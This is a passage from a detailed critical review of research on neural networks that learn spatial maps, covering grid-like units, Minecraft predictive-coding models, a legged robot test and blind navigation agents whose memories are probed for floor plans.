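The group counted a unit as grid-like if its grid score was above 0.3 and it had at least four firing fields. The second condition excludes false positives with only three fields. The 0.3 threshold is fairly low. DeepMind's 2018 threshold, which 5% of shuffled maps would pass, averaged 0.37. At that rate, 102 of the 2,048 units would pass by chance. The comparison isn't exact, because the extra conditions remove many accidental passes and inactive units can't pass at all. The two variants with different inhibition had almost no grid-like units, which also suggests that few pass by accident.

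Animal studies have often used stricter criteria. *Head direction maps remain stable despite grid map fragmentation* uses a threshold of 0.5 because the cells' scores fell into two groups with a gap there. In *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015) accepted a cell only if its score exceeded those of 99% of its own shuffled maps. Their 85 grid cells had an average score of 0.89.

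The group lowered the threshold to 0.1 for its robustness test. It trained 1,000 networks, one for each combination of ten fading rates, ten noise levels and ten masking levels, and reports that the two cell types coexisted across them. This breadth is encouraging, because earlier networks often lost their grids after small changes in settings. But a pattern that scores 0.1 can be very irregular, and in Weber and Sprekeler's simulations, between 16% and 35% of cells had a positive score before learning. The results are therefore better evidence of a widespread tendency towards a grid than of grid cells in all 1,000 networks.

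Each combination was also run only once, although the number of grid-like units varies greatly between seeds. The sweep stopped at a noise level of 0.45, so it didn't cover the network's default of 0.8.

### Mazes, joined rooms and flight

The group then compared the network with animals in altered environments. The network's connections kept changing throughout these tests, so the group's description of them as made "without retraining" is true only in the sense that the training objective stayed the same. In the hairpin test, for instance, the network went through 100,000 updates in each of four phases. For the three-dimensional test, the group trained a network on different observations and movement signals.

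A hairpin maze is an open box divided by walls into parallel corridors that the animal has to zigzag through. The network's grid patterns broke up in the maze and gradually recovered in the open arena, as grid patterns do in rats. Its place-like units kept their firing locations. The group says that the original rat study didn't report place cells, and offers this stability as a prediction. However, *Head direction maps remain stable despite grid map fragmentation*, which reanalyses data from the same study, describes place fields that repeated in every second corridor, much as the grid fields did, so the prediction conflicts with data that already existed. The difference may arise because a rat's corridors look alike, while each of the network's corridors had its own random observations.

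The break-up of the grids is a weak test too, because the program didn't smooth observations across walls. Two nearby spots on either side of a wall could give very different readings. *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning* had already shown that grids based on walking distance break up in such a maze. *Probabilistic Learning by Rodent Grid Cells* reports that a different model's grids also break up, and that rats' grids stay hexagonal when the animals run similar zigzag paths without walls. The 2026 test introduced the walls and the zigzag path together, so it can't separate their effects.

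In another test, the network explored two rooms with a wall between them and formed a separate lattice in each. After the wall disappeared, further training merged the two into one lattice. The group presents this as another prediction, but Wernle, Waaga and colleagues had already done the experiment in rats (*Integration of grid maps in merged environments*). Fields near the former wall moved almost immediately and joined the two patterns into a continuous grid there, while the patterns along the far walls stayed largely as they were. Weber and Sprekeler had also simulated this experiment.

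The group also connected two rooms by a corridor. At first the grid-like units had separate patterns in each room, but after long training some, but not all, had a lattice that spanned both. Carpenter and colleagues had seen a similar change in rats, whose grid cells initially repeated the same pattern in both rooms. Those rooms were made to look identical, so the rats probably had to use their own movements to tell them apart. The network had an easier problem because its rooms gave different observations from the start.

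In three dimensions, the network's place-like units fired in compact regions, while its grid-like units had fields with some local order but no overall lattice. *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex* (2021) reports a similar result in flying bats. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, the bats' fields had similar spacing but not similar angles, while fields in rats climbing through a maze were consistent with a random arrangement. A network that simply failed to form a lattice might also produce a partly ordered pattern, so the bat result is easy to match. The network's developers suggest that their simulated animal may have covered the space too unevenly.

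The comparison with bats has also become less certain. In *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats*, Qi and Yartsev (2026) found that individual flights mostly follow a plane, and that a hexagonal lattice on that plane describes grid-cell firing well. A closer test of the network would be to simulate an animal flying along such planes and check whether the same lattice appears in the network.

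### From prediction to finding a way

In the 2026 work, a program moved the simulated animal, usually on a smooth random walk and never toward a destination, while the network predicted what the animal would sense next. The group argues that such predictions underlie planning, but rate maps can't show whether an agent could use these units to choose a route. The grid-like units form only one module, so an agent would also need the place-like units or the observations to specify a location.

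*REMI* tests navigation more directly. Its combined network receives the sensory readings from a goal and recalls the grid code for that location. A planning network then produces a series of speeds and directions that move the grid code from the current location towards the goal, and the place-like units fill in what the animal would sense on the way. But the researchers chose the spacings of this planner's six grid modules and trained its grid units on simulated grid cells. The network that learned its own grid-like units has not been tested on planning with them.

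## Building a map from camera images in Minecraft and on a walking robot

The observations in the University of Pennsylvania group's model were smooth lists of numbers that stayed the same whichever way the animal faced. Camera images change when the camera turns, and two clearings in a forest can look alike. DeepMind's Spatial Memory Pipeline predicted which stored views would match the next image, and it also received the agent's movements. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) trained a network on images from a landscape in the video game Minecraft to generate the next image from the previous images alone.

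### From the next image to a position

Gornet and Thomson, both at Caltech, start with an argument about what prediction involves. Suppose an agent has seen the images I₀ to Iₖ, and let x stand for its position and heading, which it never receives. The probability of the next image is then

P(Iₖ₊₁ | I₀…Iₖ) = ∫ P(x₀…xₖ | I₀…Iₖ) · P(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ) · P(Iₖ₊₁ | xₖ₊₁) dx₀…dxₖ₊₁.

The integral covers every path the agent could have taken. Its three factors correspond to three steps:

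1. Infer the path so far from the images. If a bridge has just passed by and there are trees ahead, the agent has probably crossed the river into the forest.
2. Infer the next position from the path. An agent that has been walking straight will probably be a little further along the same line.
3. Generate the view from that position.

A network that worked this way would have an internal stand-in for position, although nobody had given it coordinates.

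The equation shows that a network could use positions to predict images, but not that it has to. The agent recorded 20 images per second, so each image was nearly the same as the last. A network could predict fairly well by slightly enlarging the previous image, because that is roughly how the view changes when the camera moves forward. The trained network's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.094, but Gornet and Thomson don't compare this with the error from repeating the last image.

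Gornet (2027), in *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping*, a doctoral thesis defended in July 2026, proves a stronger result. It treats the world as a graph, in which places are joined by single steps and each place has a certain appearance. Suppose a model is also a graph of this kind and can produce exactly the same sequences of views as the world. The two graphs must then have the same layout, provided that both meet three conditions:

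- The paths cover every place and every link between places.
- The first view on a path identifies where the path starts, and the places one step away from any given place all look different.
- No two places have the same set of possible future views.

The third condition fails in an endless corridor whose rooms repeat in the order red, green, blue. A loop of three rooms produces the same views, so a model can predict perfectly with only three states. Its map would give the agent's position only as a remainder after division by three, much as a single grid module does. In Gornet's own example, the map of a flat world whose scenery repeats in one direction is a cylinder.

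The theorem's conditions are strict. If paths can start anywhere, the second condition requires every place to look different, which leaves no perceptual aliasing to overcome. The theorem also requires exact reproduction of every possible sequence, while a trained network only approximates the sequences it has seen. It shows that we can recover which places are next to each other, but not that distances between a neural network's latent states will match distances in the world. Whether a real network forms a useful map therefore has to be tested experimentally.

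### The network and its Minecraft world

Gornet and Thomson's world measured 40 by 65 lattice units. It had a cave that served as a landmark, a forest where many spots looked alike, and a river that the agent could cross only by a bridge.

The network's encoder, a standard convolutional network (ResNet-18), compresses each image separately. An attention layer with eight heads then combines the compressed images, giving some more weight than others. Its output is the latent state, which the decoder, built like the encoder in reverse, expands into a predicted image. Extra connections carry information from the encoder to the decoder.

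Gornet and Thomson trained the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual images, making 200 passes over 82,630 samples. If each sample is one image, the samples amount to about 69 minutes of video. The network received no positions, headings or velocities.

The main results come from a network that received ten past images covering only half a second, so it can't keep track of a long journey as the path-integrating networks do. It must infer the agent's location from those images and what its connections have stored about this particular world, so it would need new training for a different one. *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) instead describes a model that predicts the shape of the open space around a viewer in real cities and keeps its map in an explicit memory it can update.

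### How accurately the latent state gives position

To test for a map, Gornet and Thomson trained a second neural network as a probe to predict the agent's true position from the latent state. The average error was 5.04 units, and more than 80% of errors were below 7.3 units. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 units along each axis to the true position would give about the same accuracy. For comparison, always guessing the centre of the world would give an average error of about 20 units if the agent's positions were evenly spread. The latent state therefore contains a good deal of information about position, though not enough to tell neighbouring spots apart reliably.

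They also checked whether places that are further apart have latent states that are further apart. For pairs of moments within 100 time steps of each other on the same path, they fitted the curve

‖z − z′‖ = α log ‖x − x′‖ + β,

where z and z′ are the latent states, x and x′ the positions, and α and β are constants. The correlation was 0.827.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, latent distance changes as much between 1 and 2 units away as between 10 and 20. It is therefore more useful for telling nearby places apart than for measuring the exact distance to a faraway goal. The 100 steps also cover only five seconds at 20 images per second, so the test provides little evidence about places on opposite sides of the world.

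An earlier workshop paper on the project, *Neural networks learn an environment's geometry in latent space*, reports that the relationship between latent and physical distance also depends on how distinctive the views are, measured by how much an image reveals about position.

### Comparison with a network that sees one image

A network might appear to have a map simply because nearby places look similar. To test this, Gornet and Thomson trained an autoencoder, which compresses a single image and then reconstructs it. Its design was similar to that of the network they were testing, and it received the same amount of training. The Minecraft landscape has a stretch of forest on each side of a body of water. The two stretches look alike, so an autoencoder may give them similar codes even though each is closer to the water than to the other.

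The researchers also built a ring-shaped corridor with five rooms coloured red, green, red, blue and yellow. The two red rooms were identical.

| | Predicts from past images | Reconstructs one image |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape: 80% of position errors are below | 7.3 units | 13.1 units |
| Landscape: information about physical distance | 0.627 bits | 0.227 bits |
| Corridor: average position error | 0.071 units | 5.004 units |
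| Corridor: correlation of latent and physical distance | 0.827 | 0.288 |

(The corridor correlation of 0.827 is identical to the one for the landscape, so one of them may be a copying error.)

The probe placed the autoencoder's codes for the left red room in the right red room. Gornet and Thomson prove that it could not have told the two rooms apart, because any calculation that starts from an image alone gives the same answer for every place that produces that image.

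They conclude that prediction is necessary for mapping such a world, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The autoencoder lacked both the past images and the prediction task, and results in the supplement suggest that the past images made most of the difference. When the predicting network was given only one past image, its position errors were high in many parts of the world. They fell with five images and again with ten. The encoder's output, before the attention layer combined the images, also gave errors similar to the autoencoder's. A fairer control would be a network that receives ten images and only has to reconstruct them.

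The same proof applies to clips. If every image in a clip shows the inside of one red room, an identical clip could come from the other red room. The predictor had very low error in the corridor, so its images must usually have shown something outside the room, either because a neighbouring room was in view or because the clip went back far enough in time.

### Localized units and the direction to a goal

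Gornet and Thomson next looked at 128 individual units in the latent state. They counted a unit as active when its value was in the top tenth of its range of recorded values. Each unit was active mainly in one region, like a place cell. Each region covered 9.8% of the world on average, but the supplement shows that this size largely reflects the threshold, so it is less informative than the concentration of each unit's activity in one area. Together the regions covered the whole world, and the combination of active units was unique in 87.6% of its squares. When the researchers removed the forest's trees and put them back at random, the old and new regions still overlapped by 83% of their combined area, so the units were not responding to particular trees.

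The likeness to place cells may not mean much, as Gornet and Thomson acknowledge, because place-like units are common in simpler networks and could be an artifact of simplified inputs. They also tried networks with a narrow and a wide middle section. Both predicted images about equally well, but they describe place-like units only in the wide version. As with grid-like units in other networks, the place-like firing depended on a design choice that made little difference to performance. They report no grid-like units.

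The last test concerned vector navigation. The researchers turned the latent state at each of two places into a list of 128 ones and zeros, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a linear decoder to convert the result into the displacement between the places:

x₁ − x₂ = W(z₁ − z₂) + b.

On average, the distance was wrong by 7.89 units and the direction by 30.6 degrees. A walker that started 30 degrees off course towards a goal 20 units away and never corrected its heading would miss by about 10 units. It could do better by repeating the calculation on the way, but no agent tried to navigate with this code.

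The test adds less to the position probe than it might seem, because if a weighted sum of the units gives position, the difference between two such sums gives the displacement. Place codes usually work poorly over long distances. The decoder avoids this problem by learning where each unit's region lies, but it needs true positions to do so. DeepMind's agent, by contrast, had to learn from reward how to use its goal code.

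### What the planned routes supplied

A program chose where the agent went. It picked random destinations and planned a path to each one with A* search, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest route on a map with known obstacles. The network only learned from the resulting images. An agent in an unfamiliar place would have to work out how to explore everywhere and how to get around the river, but here the search algorithm solved both problems because it already had the layout of the world.

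The Spatial Memory Pipeline formed a spatial code from images and self-motion in 2020. This qualifies the claim in *Neural Network Learns to Build Maps Using Minecraft*, Caltech's July 2024 announcement of the journal version, that Gornet and Thomson's neural network was the first shown to create its own map. Their advance was to do without self-motion, but they still relied on a planner with a map.

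The choice of routes can affect the map a network learns. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues studied this in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), using a simulated maze that branches like a tree, with 127 locations and one reward. Their agent learned to predict its next location and the chance of a reward there. At each step of exploration, it had a fixed probability of switching to reward-seeking, and the researchers varied this probability without changing the model.

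Across 30 runs, agents that explored more predicted the effects of their moves more accurately and had better-organized latent states, with clearer separation between moves into the maze and moves back out. Agents that often sought the reward saw less of the maze and sometimes failed to learn where the reward was. The agents that reached it fastest had a switching probability of only about 2.5 to 5%. This model received its current location at every step, so it didn't have to work out its location from images. Even so, the result suggests that Gornet and Thomson's method might work less well with less exploration, because random destinations across the whole world gave their network unusually good coverage.

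Gornet later proposed a way for an agent to choose its own routes. The agent explores, uses prediction to map what it has seen, finds the edge of that map, and travels there to try something new. In a finite world where the agent can get from any place to any other, each round adds at least one new link, so the agent must eventually map the whole world. The proof assumes the agent maps the explored part perfectly in every round. The thesis also describes a version for neural networks and methods for planning routes on the learned map, but reports no experiments with either.

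The planned routes also made the images easier to predict, because the agent rarely turned much. When Gornet and Thomson added random turns, the network's position errors grew towards the autoencoder's. The same happened when they recorded two images per second instead of 20, even though ten images then covered five seconds. The network gets no information about the agent's movements, so it may struggle to connect successive views that have little in common.

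### Adding a motion signal

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, tested whether information about movement would improve this kind of map. (This is a different Yu from the co-author of the 2020 work on successor representations.) They used Gornet and Thomson's design and gave it a second output, a prediction of how far the agent had moved, in the form of 3,600 place-cell activities. A separate motion module calculated the target for this output from the agent's velocities. The training error was

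Σₜ MSE(Îₜ, Iₜ) + λ Σₜ KL(p̂ₜ ‖ pₜ),

where Îₜ and Iₜ are the predicted and actual images, p̂ₜ is the network's second output, and pₜ is the motion module's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and λ sets how much the second task counts. After training, the network no longer needs the motion module or the velocities, so any improvement reflects what it has learned to extract from images.

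Yu and colleagues trained the motion module on simulated rat journeys in a square arena. The module received velocities and had to output the activity of place cells, calculated from the true position. These targets were centre-surround, like those of the Stanford networks. Yu and colleagues then froze the module and used it in the Minecraft worlds.

In this pretraining, the position labels taught the module to add up velocities and gave it a spatial code for the result, but they contained no information about where anything was in Minecraft. The module started every ten-image clip from position (0, 0), so its output represented only movement since the start of the clip, which one could also find by adding up the velocities. Yu and colleagues say they don't treat self-motion as an explicit supervision signal, but their equations use it as a training target with an adjustable weight.

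### Results in three worlds

Yu and colleagues trained the network from scratch in each of three Minecraft worlds. The first had two identical-looking rooms that partly overlapped, with a few coloured flags as landmarks. The second was an indoor space with windows, a moving minecart, and light that changed with the weather and time of day. The third was Gornet and Thomson's landscape. The table shows how much each error fell compared with the same network without a motion signal. The last column is for a simpler version that used plain velocities instead of the motion module.

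| World | Position error, motion module | Next-image error, motion module | Next-image error, plain velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rooms | −14.1% | −41.8% | −43.0% |
| Changing indoor space | −5.1% | −14.0% | −14.4% |
| Forest, cave and river | −16.0% | −14.7% | −12.7% |

Movement information clearly helped predict images, particularly where places looked alike. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* also reports that better self-localization improved image prediction. But in Yu and colleagues' tests, plain velocities worked about as well as the pretrained module, so the large reduction in the first world is not evidence that the module's special design helped.

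The evidence for the motion module is that it improved the map. It reduced the position error in all three worlds, whereas plain velocities reduced it in some and increased it in others. The module also did more to keep neighbouring places close together in the latent state. One measure of this is the overlap between a sample's nearest neighbours before and after encoding, minus the overlap expected by chance. This measure rose by 6.9% in the identical rooms and by about 32% in the other two worlds.

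The gains in position accuracy varied with the settings. In the identical rooms, Yu and colleagues tried three values of λ, and the position error fell by 8.9%, 14.1% and 3.4%. When they replaced the KL term with a squared error, the position error rose by 3%. They averaged the position error over the last 20 passes of training but report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is chance. Next-image prediction improved much more consistently, by 41.8 to 43.6% across all these settings.

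When the squared-error version also had to match the motion module's grid-like activity, position error fell by 13.7% instead of rising by 3%. This is a hint that grid-like activity can organize a map made from images, but it is a single comparison. Yu and colleagues also mention exploratory experiments in which imposing grid-like patterns directly could conflict with what the network was learning from images.

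### Spikes, thresholds and grid-like units

The motion module is a recurrent network of 256 units with three features based on neurons. A unit spikes only when its internal voltage reaches a threshold, the thresholds change during training, and the size of each spike can vary. With all three features, the module's error in tracking position was 67.8% lower than with plain spikes and 19.1% lower than in a standard network with continuous activity. With only 128 units, the error was 90% lower than in the standard network.

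Grid-like patterns formed in the full module and in a version with plain spikes and trainable thresholds. The standard network formed square patterns, and the spiking versions without trainable thresholds formed no clear grids. All the networks learned from the same centre-surround targets, so here too the targets alone did not determine whether hexagons appeared.

The comparison with the standard network is not entirely fair, because Yu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate ten times lower after it failed to learn at the higher rate. They report that it needed about 500,000 training steps to reach an error that the full module reached in 50,000, but the lower learning rate could account for much of that difference. They also reduced its weight decay tenfold, and weight decay affected how well the Stanford networks tracked position outside their training arena.

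### Ten trials on a four-legged robot

Yu and colleagues also tested the method on a walking robot in an indoor area called EDEN, which had a curved path, a bridge, a pond, gravel piles and plants. A person steered the robot along the path by remote control while it recorded images and velocities. Because there was little data, the researchers started from an image encoder already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained one version of the network with the motion module and one without.

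For the test, they chose four landmarks and stored the latent states the network had produced near each. The robot compared its current latent state with the stored ones, took the closest match as the nearest landmark, and followed a stored series of waypoints to it. The version trained with the motion module succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the other version in four of ten. In every failure, the robot chose the second-closest landmark instead of the closest.

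The difference is large, but there were few trials. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 if the trials were independent. The trials also tested a narrow skill. The robot had to recognize which of four familiar landmarks was nearest, on a path it had already travelled, and then follow the stored waypoints. It did not have to plan a route, find a shortcut or explore.

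The result shows that training with a motion signal can make a network's latent states more dependable on real camera images. Yu and colleagues suggest that it could support navigation without SLAM, but they didn't compare the robot with a SLAM system. They also didn't test the robot with a version trained on plain velocities, which had predicted images just as well in Minecraft. The robot's nine successes therefore can't be credited specifically to the pretrained module.

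## Maps in the memory of agents that navigate without sight

In the Minecraft and robot experiments, a program or a person chose the routes. DeepMind's 2018 agent chose its own moves, but its grid network learned from true positions. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained by reward alone to find their way through unfamiliar houses. The agents had no camera, no touch sensor and no component designed to hold a map, but Wijmans told Georgia Tech (2023) that "the result was mapping".

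### What the agents sensed

The houses were digital replicas of real buildings, with 483 scenes used for training and 18 for testing. On each trip, the agent received the coordinates of a goal up to 30 m away, such as 5 m ahead and 2 m to the left of where it started. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. A trip succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

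At every step, the agent received its exact position and heading relative to the start, the goal's coordinates and its own last action. Within half a metre of the goal, it also received its distance from the goal. The simulator had already added up the agent's movements, though Wijmans and colleagues describe the agent as sensing only its own movement. The agent therefore didn't have to integrate its path, and no errors built up. It could always find the direction of the goal by subtracting its position from the goal's. In terms of SLAM, the agent only had to do the mapping because the simulator did the localization.

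The agent had no information about walls. On every test trip, the shortest route was at least 10% longer than the straight line, so the agent couldn't just go straight to the goal. The coordinates were measured from a new starting point and heading each time, so the agent couldn't use them to recognize a house.

The network was an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each unit stores two numbers, so the memory held 3,072 numbers, all reset to zero at the start of each trip. For each step, the agent earned the amount by which the step shortened its remaining route, minus 0.001, and it earned 2.5 for stopping at the goal. The simulator calculated the remaining route from the true floor plan, so a step into a dead end could lower the agent's reward even if it brought the agent closer to the goal in a straight line. Over about two billion training steps, the agent learned much more about walls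 from these rewards than it would have from a single reward on arrival. It received no reward in the test houses.

### Success rates, wall-following and memory

Wijmans and colleagues measured path efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's path. An agent that walks 16 m when the shortest route is 10 m scores 62.5%, and a failed trip scores zero.

| Agent | Trips completed | Average path efficiency |
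|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following rule with the better direction supplied | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The wall-following rule is one of a family of methods called Bug algorithms. An agent using it heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall round to the other side. It normally has to guess whether to go left or right, but in the version in the table it was always given the better direction. The blind agent took shorter routes than the rule produced, even without that help, although it failed on about one trip in twenty and the rule never failed. The blind agent took much longer routes than the agent with the camera, which had trained on a larger set of houses, but completed about as many trips.

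The blind agents also followed walls, spending most of each trip near one even though detours reduced their reward. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that following walls was a good strategy in an unfamiliar house for an agent that can find obstacles only by bumping into them. To test this, they trained other agents, each in a single house with fixed coordinates. Those agents learned nearly perfect routes and did not follow walls, but they completed no trips in other houses.

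To find out how far back the agent's memory mattered, the researchers rebuilt it at each step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving up to about 1,000 observations, during which an agent covers 89 m on average. The exact number is uncertain because the agent had never trained with a shortened memory. Agents trained with a fixed limit did better at that limit, but even those limited to 256 steps, the most the researchers could feasibly train with, did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

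### The inherited-memory test

An agent could use its memory for hundreds of steps without having a map. For a more direct test, Wijmans and colleagues adapted a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's path. The version for artificial agents worked like this:

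1. An agent travels from a start to a goal in a house that is new to it.
2. The researchers copy its final memory into another agent of the same design.
3. The inheriting agent makes the same trip, with the usual readings of position and heading.

The inheriting agent learned to use such memories through its own reward-based training. This training did not affect the original agent, which therefore had no incentive to store anything for a successor.

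The inheriting agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the original. Wijmans and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the inheriting agent began with an empty memory. In the other, it inherited the memory of an untrained network that had received the same observations along the same path. The two controls performed equally well. With the trained agent's memory, efficiency was 13 percentage points higher than in either control, and the success rate was 4 points higher. An LSTM therefore has to learn to produce a useful memory of a house.

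The 13-point difference is a better measure of the memory's value than the 22 points between the original and inheriting agents. An inheriting agent with an empty memory must have scored about 72%, well above the original. Some of that advantage comes from leaving out the 5% of trips that the original agent had failed. Without those zeros, the original would have scored about 66%. This also weakens the researchers' comparison with the best sighted agents, which had no earlier trip to draw on.

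The inherited memory helped just as much on the return trip from goal to start, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat. The inheriting agent also skipped many of the original's excursions, which are stretches of path that loop back close to where they began. The researchers marked excursions by hand in 216 trips and found at least one in 62% of the trips. The excursions averaged 101 steps. The measure of how much the inheriting agent cut out was 0.52 with the trained memory and between 0.21 and 0.25 with the controls.

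Some shortcuts crossed ground the original agent had never walked on, for instance by cutting diagonally across a room when the original had followed two of its walls. On trips where the original had been less efficient than average, the inheriting agent was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the original's path, little more than one forward step, and 0.55 m on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the controls, which would have strayed from the original path too. The evidence that the memory helps an agent skip loops is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps an agent cross unexplored space.

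In a further test, the inheriting agent received no readings of position or heading. It had only the inherited memory and its own actions to work from, so it had to integrate its path and allow for collisions. It often completed trips of up to 5 m, and did better on the return trip, where it could begin by turning round and walking forward. It learned to turn round only after the researchers added a reward for facing the right way.

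### Floor plans, collisions and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues next trained a probe to draw a floor plan of the areas within 2.5 m of the original agent's path, using the agent's final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover. Two areas of equal size that overlap by half would score 33%. In houses new to both the agent and the probe, the average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network.

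Some of the detail in the decoded floor plans came from the probe itself. When an agent had walked along one wall, the probe often drew another parallel to it, because it had learned that houses have corridors. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the probe needed what it had learned about houses as well as the agent's memory. A good record of the agent's path would also reveal much of the floor plan, since the agent can walk only through free space. Training a probe on the true path would have shown how much more than a path the memory contained, but the researchers didn't do this.

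A simpler, linear probe predicted with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision. Only 10 of the 3,072 values were enough for 96% accuracy. The agent had no collision sensor, but it could detect a collision when a forward move changed its position by less than usual. The probe covered only the latest action, so this result doesn't show that the memory stored the locations of past collisions.

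Another probe estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a probe that received memories from unrelated trips. The errors were larger for places the agent had visited on a detour, so the memory apparently kept the parts of the route that led to the goal and lost many of the detours.

This helps explain the shortcuts, because an inheriting agent can't easily retrace a loop that its memory barely records. But it also makes the memory less like a floor plan, which would include dead ends that a later trip might need. The inheriting agent only travelled between the same two points as the original, so the results are compatible with a memory of one improved route and some of the space around it. A trip to a third place would have been a stronger test of a map. Wijmans and colleagues say their findings don't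 fully meet O'Keefe and Nadel's definition of a cognitive map, which requires an agent to reach a goal from any starting point without being given that starting point.

They did not look for grid-like units and left open whether any had formed.

### Information a probe can extract and information an agent uses

Even if a probe can reconstruct a floor plan from an agent's memory, that floor plan may have no effect on where the agent goes. For example, these agents received their position as an input, so a probe might find it in their memory even if it never influenced a move.

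The inherited-memory test is better evidence of a usable map because it measures navigation instead of the quality of a drawing. However, the inheriting agent learned to interpret the memory during its own training, much as a probe does. The test shows that an agent of this design can learn to use what the memory contains, but not that the original agent used it in the same way. The original agent navigated worse when its memory was shortened, so it must have used information from hundreds of steps earlier, but this could have been a few useful facts rather than a map.

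Changing part of the memory and watching what the agent does would be more conclusive. When DeepMind's researchers gave the agent a false goal code, it went to the wrong place. To test a map, one could alter the values that represent a wall and see whether the agent walks around a wall that isn't there. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, had already combined probes with a cruder intervention in visual navigation agents. The probes recovered which nearby locations the agent could reach, and masking certain individual neurons changed its behaviour dramatically.

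Wijmans and colleagues also tried their floor-plan probe on an agent with a depth camera. The probe's predictions from the trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than those from an untrained network's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gave equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). They suggest that a camera lets an agent solve the task without building a detailed map. They couldn't run the inherited-memory test on sighted agents because those agents' routes were already close to the shortest possible.

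### Reward-trained agents since 2023

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a sighted agent on a real robot over 262 trips. They report that the agent's memory held elements of the scene's layout and information gathered while exploring. They also found evidence that the memory held fairly precise plans over a limited horizon, and that the agent's learned estimate of future reward was related to longer-term planning.

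Position targets made a large difference in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025). The agents searched for food and water in a world of 96 by 96 squares while avoiding predators, and saw only the 9 by 11 squares around them. They explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. A linear probe of the network's activity could estimate an agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future.

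These agents had an extra output that learned to predict their true position relative to the start, although the paper presents their planning-like behaviour as emerging without an explicit model of the world. Without this output, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. A nonlinear probe might have found something that the linear one missed. Still, the result suggests that the findings from the blind agents depend on their having received their exact position as an input. In both studies, the simulator provided position, so the agents did not have to learn to track it from reward alone.

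Language-model agents can also hold some spatial information, although their training is very different. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that recovered a coarse map of a grid world from a model's internal activity. The probes marked the goal's true square 83 to 99% of the time, but they often marked neighbouring squares too, so this figure overstates how precisely the model located the goal. The probes' accuracy fell on larger grids and after the model had reasoned about its next move.

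Two studies tested whether an agent uses the spatial information that researchers find in it. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent on random 10-by-10 mazes in which it could see only the nearest 3 by 3 squares. After each success, the agent returned to the start with its memory intact, and its routes became shorter. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

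Jin and Jia turned the agent's paths into small images and looked for combinations of values in its hidden state that correlated with the images. The ten strongest correlations were all above 0.8. They then set these parts of the hidden state to values recorded from the best path through the maze. The agent typically settled on a successful route after about 50 steps instead of 250, even when they replaced the rest of its hidden state with random values.

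This is good evidence that the agent can act on that information. The opposite test is less convincing. Jin and Jia write that performance collapsed when they randomized the important values and kept the others, but their histogram shows the typical time returning to about 250 steps, as in a normal run. Randomizing these values removed the benefit of the transplant without clearly making the agent worse than usual. The values could also encode a good route rather than the maze's layout, because the start and goal stayed the same.

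Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained a sighted agent to find an invisible reward in a fixed maze. The agent's memory was a set of hand-built chains of units. A visual feature activated the start of a chain, and the activity moved along it one unit per step, so the activity's position recorded how long ago the feature had appeared. Only about 2.5% of the inputs to these chains were active at a time. With training, many units began to fire in particular parts of the maze, like place cells.

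The researchers then scrambled the outgoing connections of 32 units in a later layer. When they chose the units whose activity revealed the least about location, the agent still reached the goal every time, in 1,065 frames on average. When they chose the units whose activity revealed the most, the success rate fell by 4.9%, but the average trip took 2,794 frames. The location-sensitive units mattered for finding an efficient route. Lin and colleagues don't say whether the two groups were equally active overall, so some of the difference could come from scrambling more active units.

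The same study included an agent with a standard LSTM and unrestricted visual input. It succeeded on 93% of trips, compared with 86% for the agent with the chains, and its units had no compact firing fields like those of place cells.

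## Whether learned maps are reliable enough for navigation

The simulator gave the blind agents in the previous section their exact position at every step. A robot usually has to estimate its position, and it uses its map to correct the estimate, so an error in one can spread to the other. This can happen with both engineered and learned maps, but they differ in how well they limit these errors and how easily an engineer can find the cause.

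### Drift and landmarks

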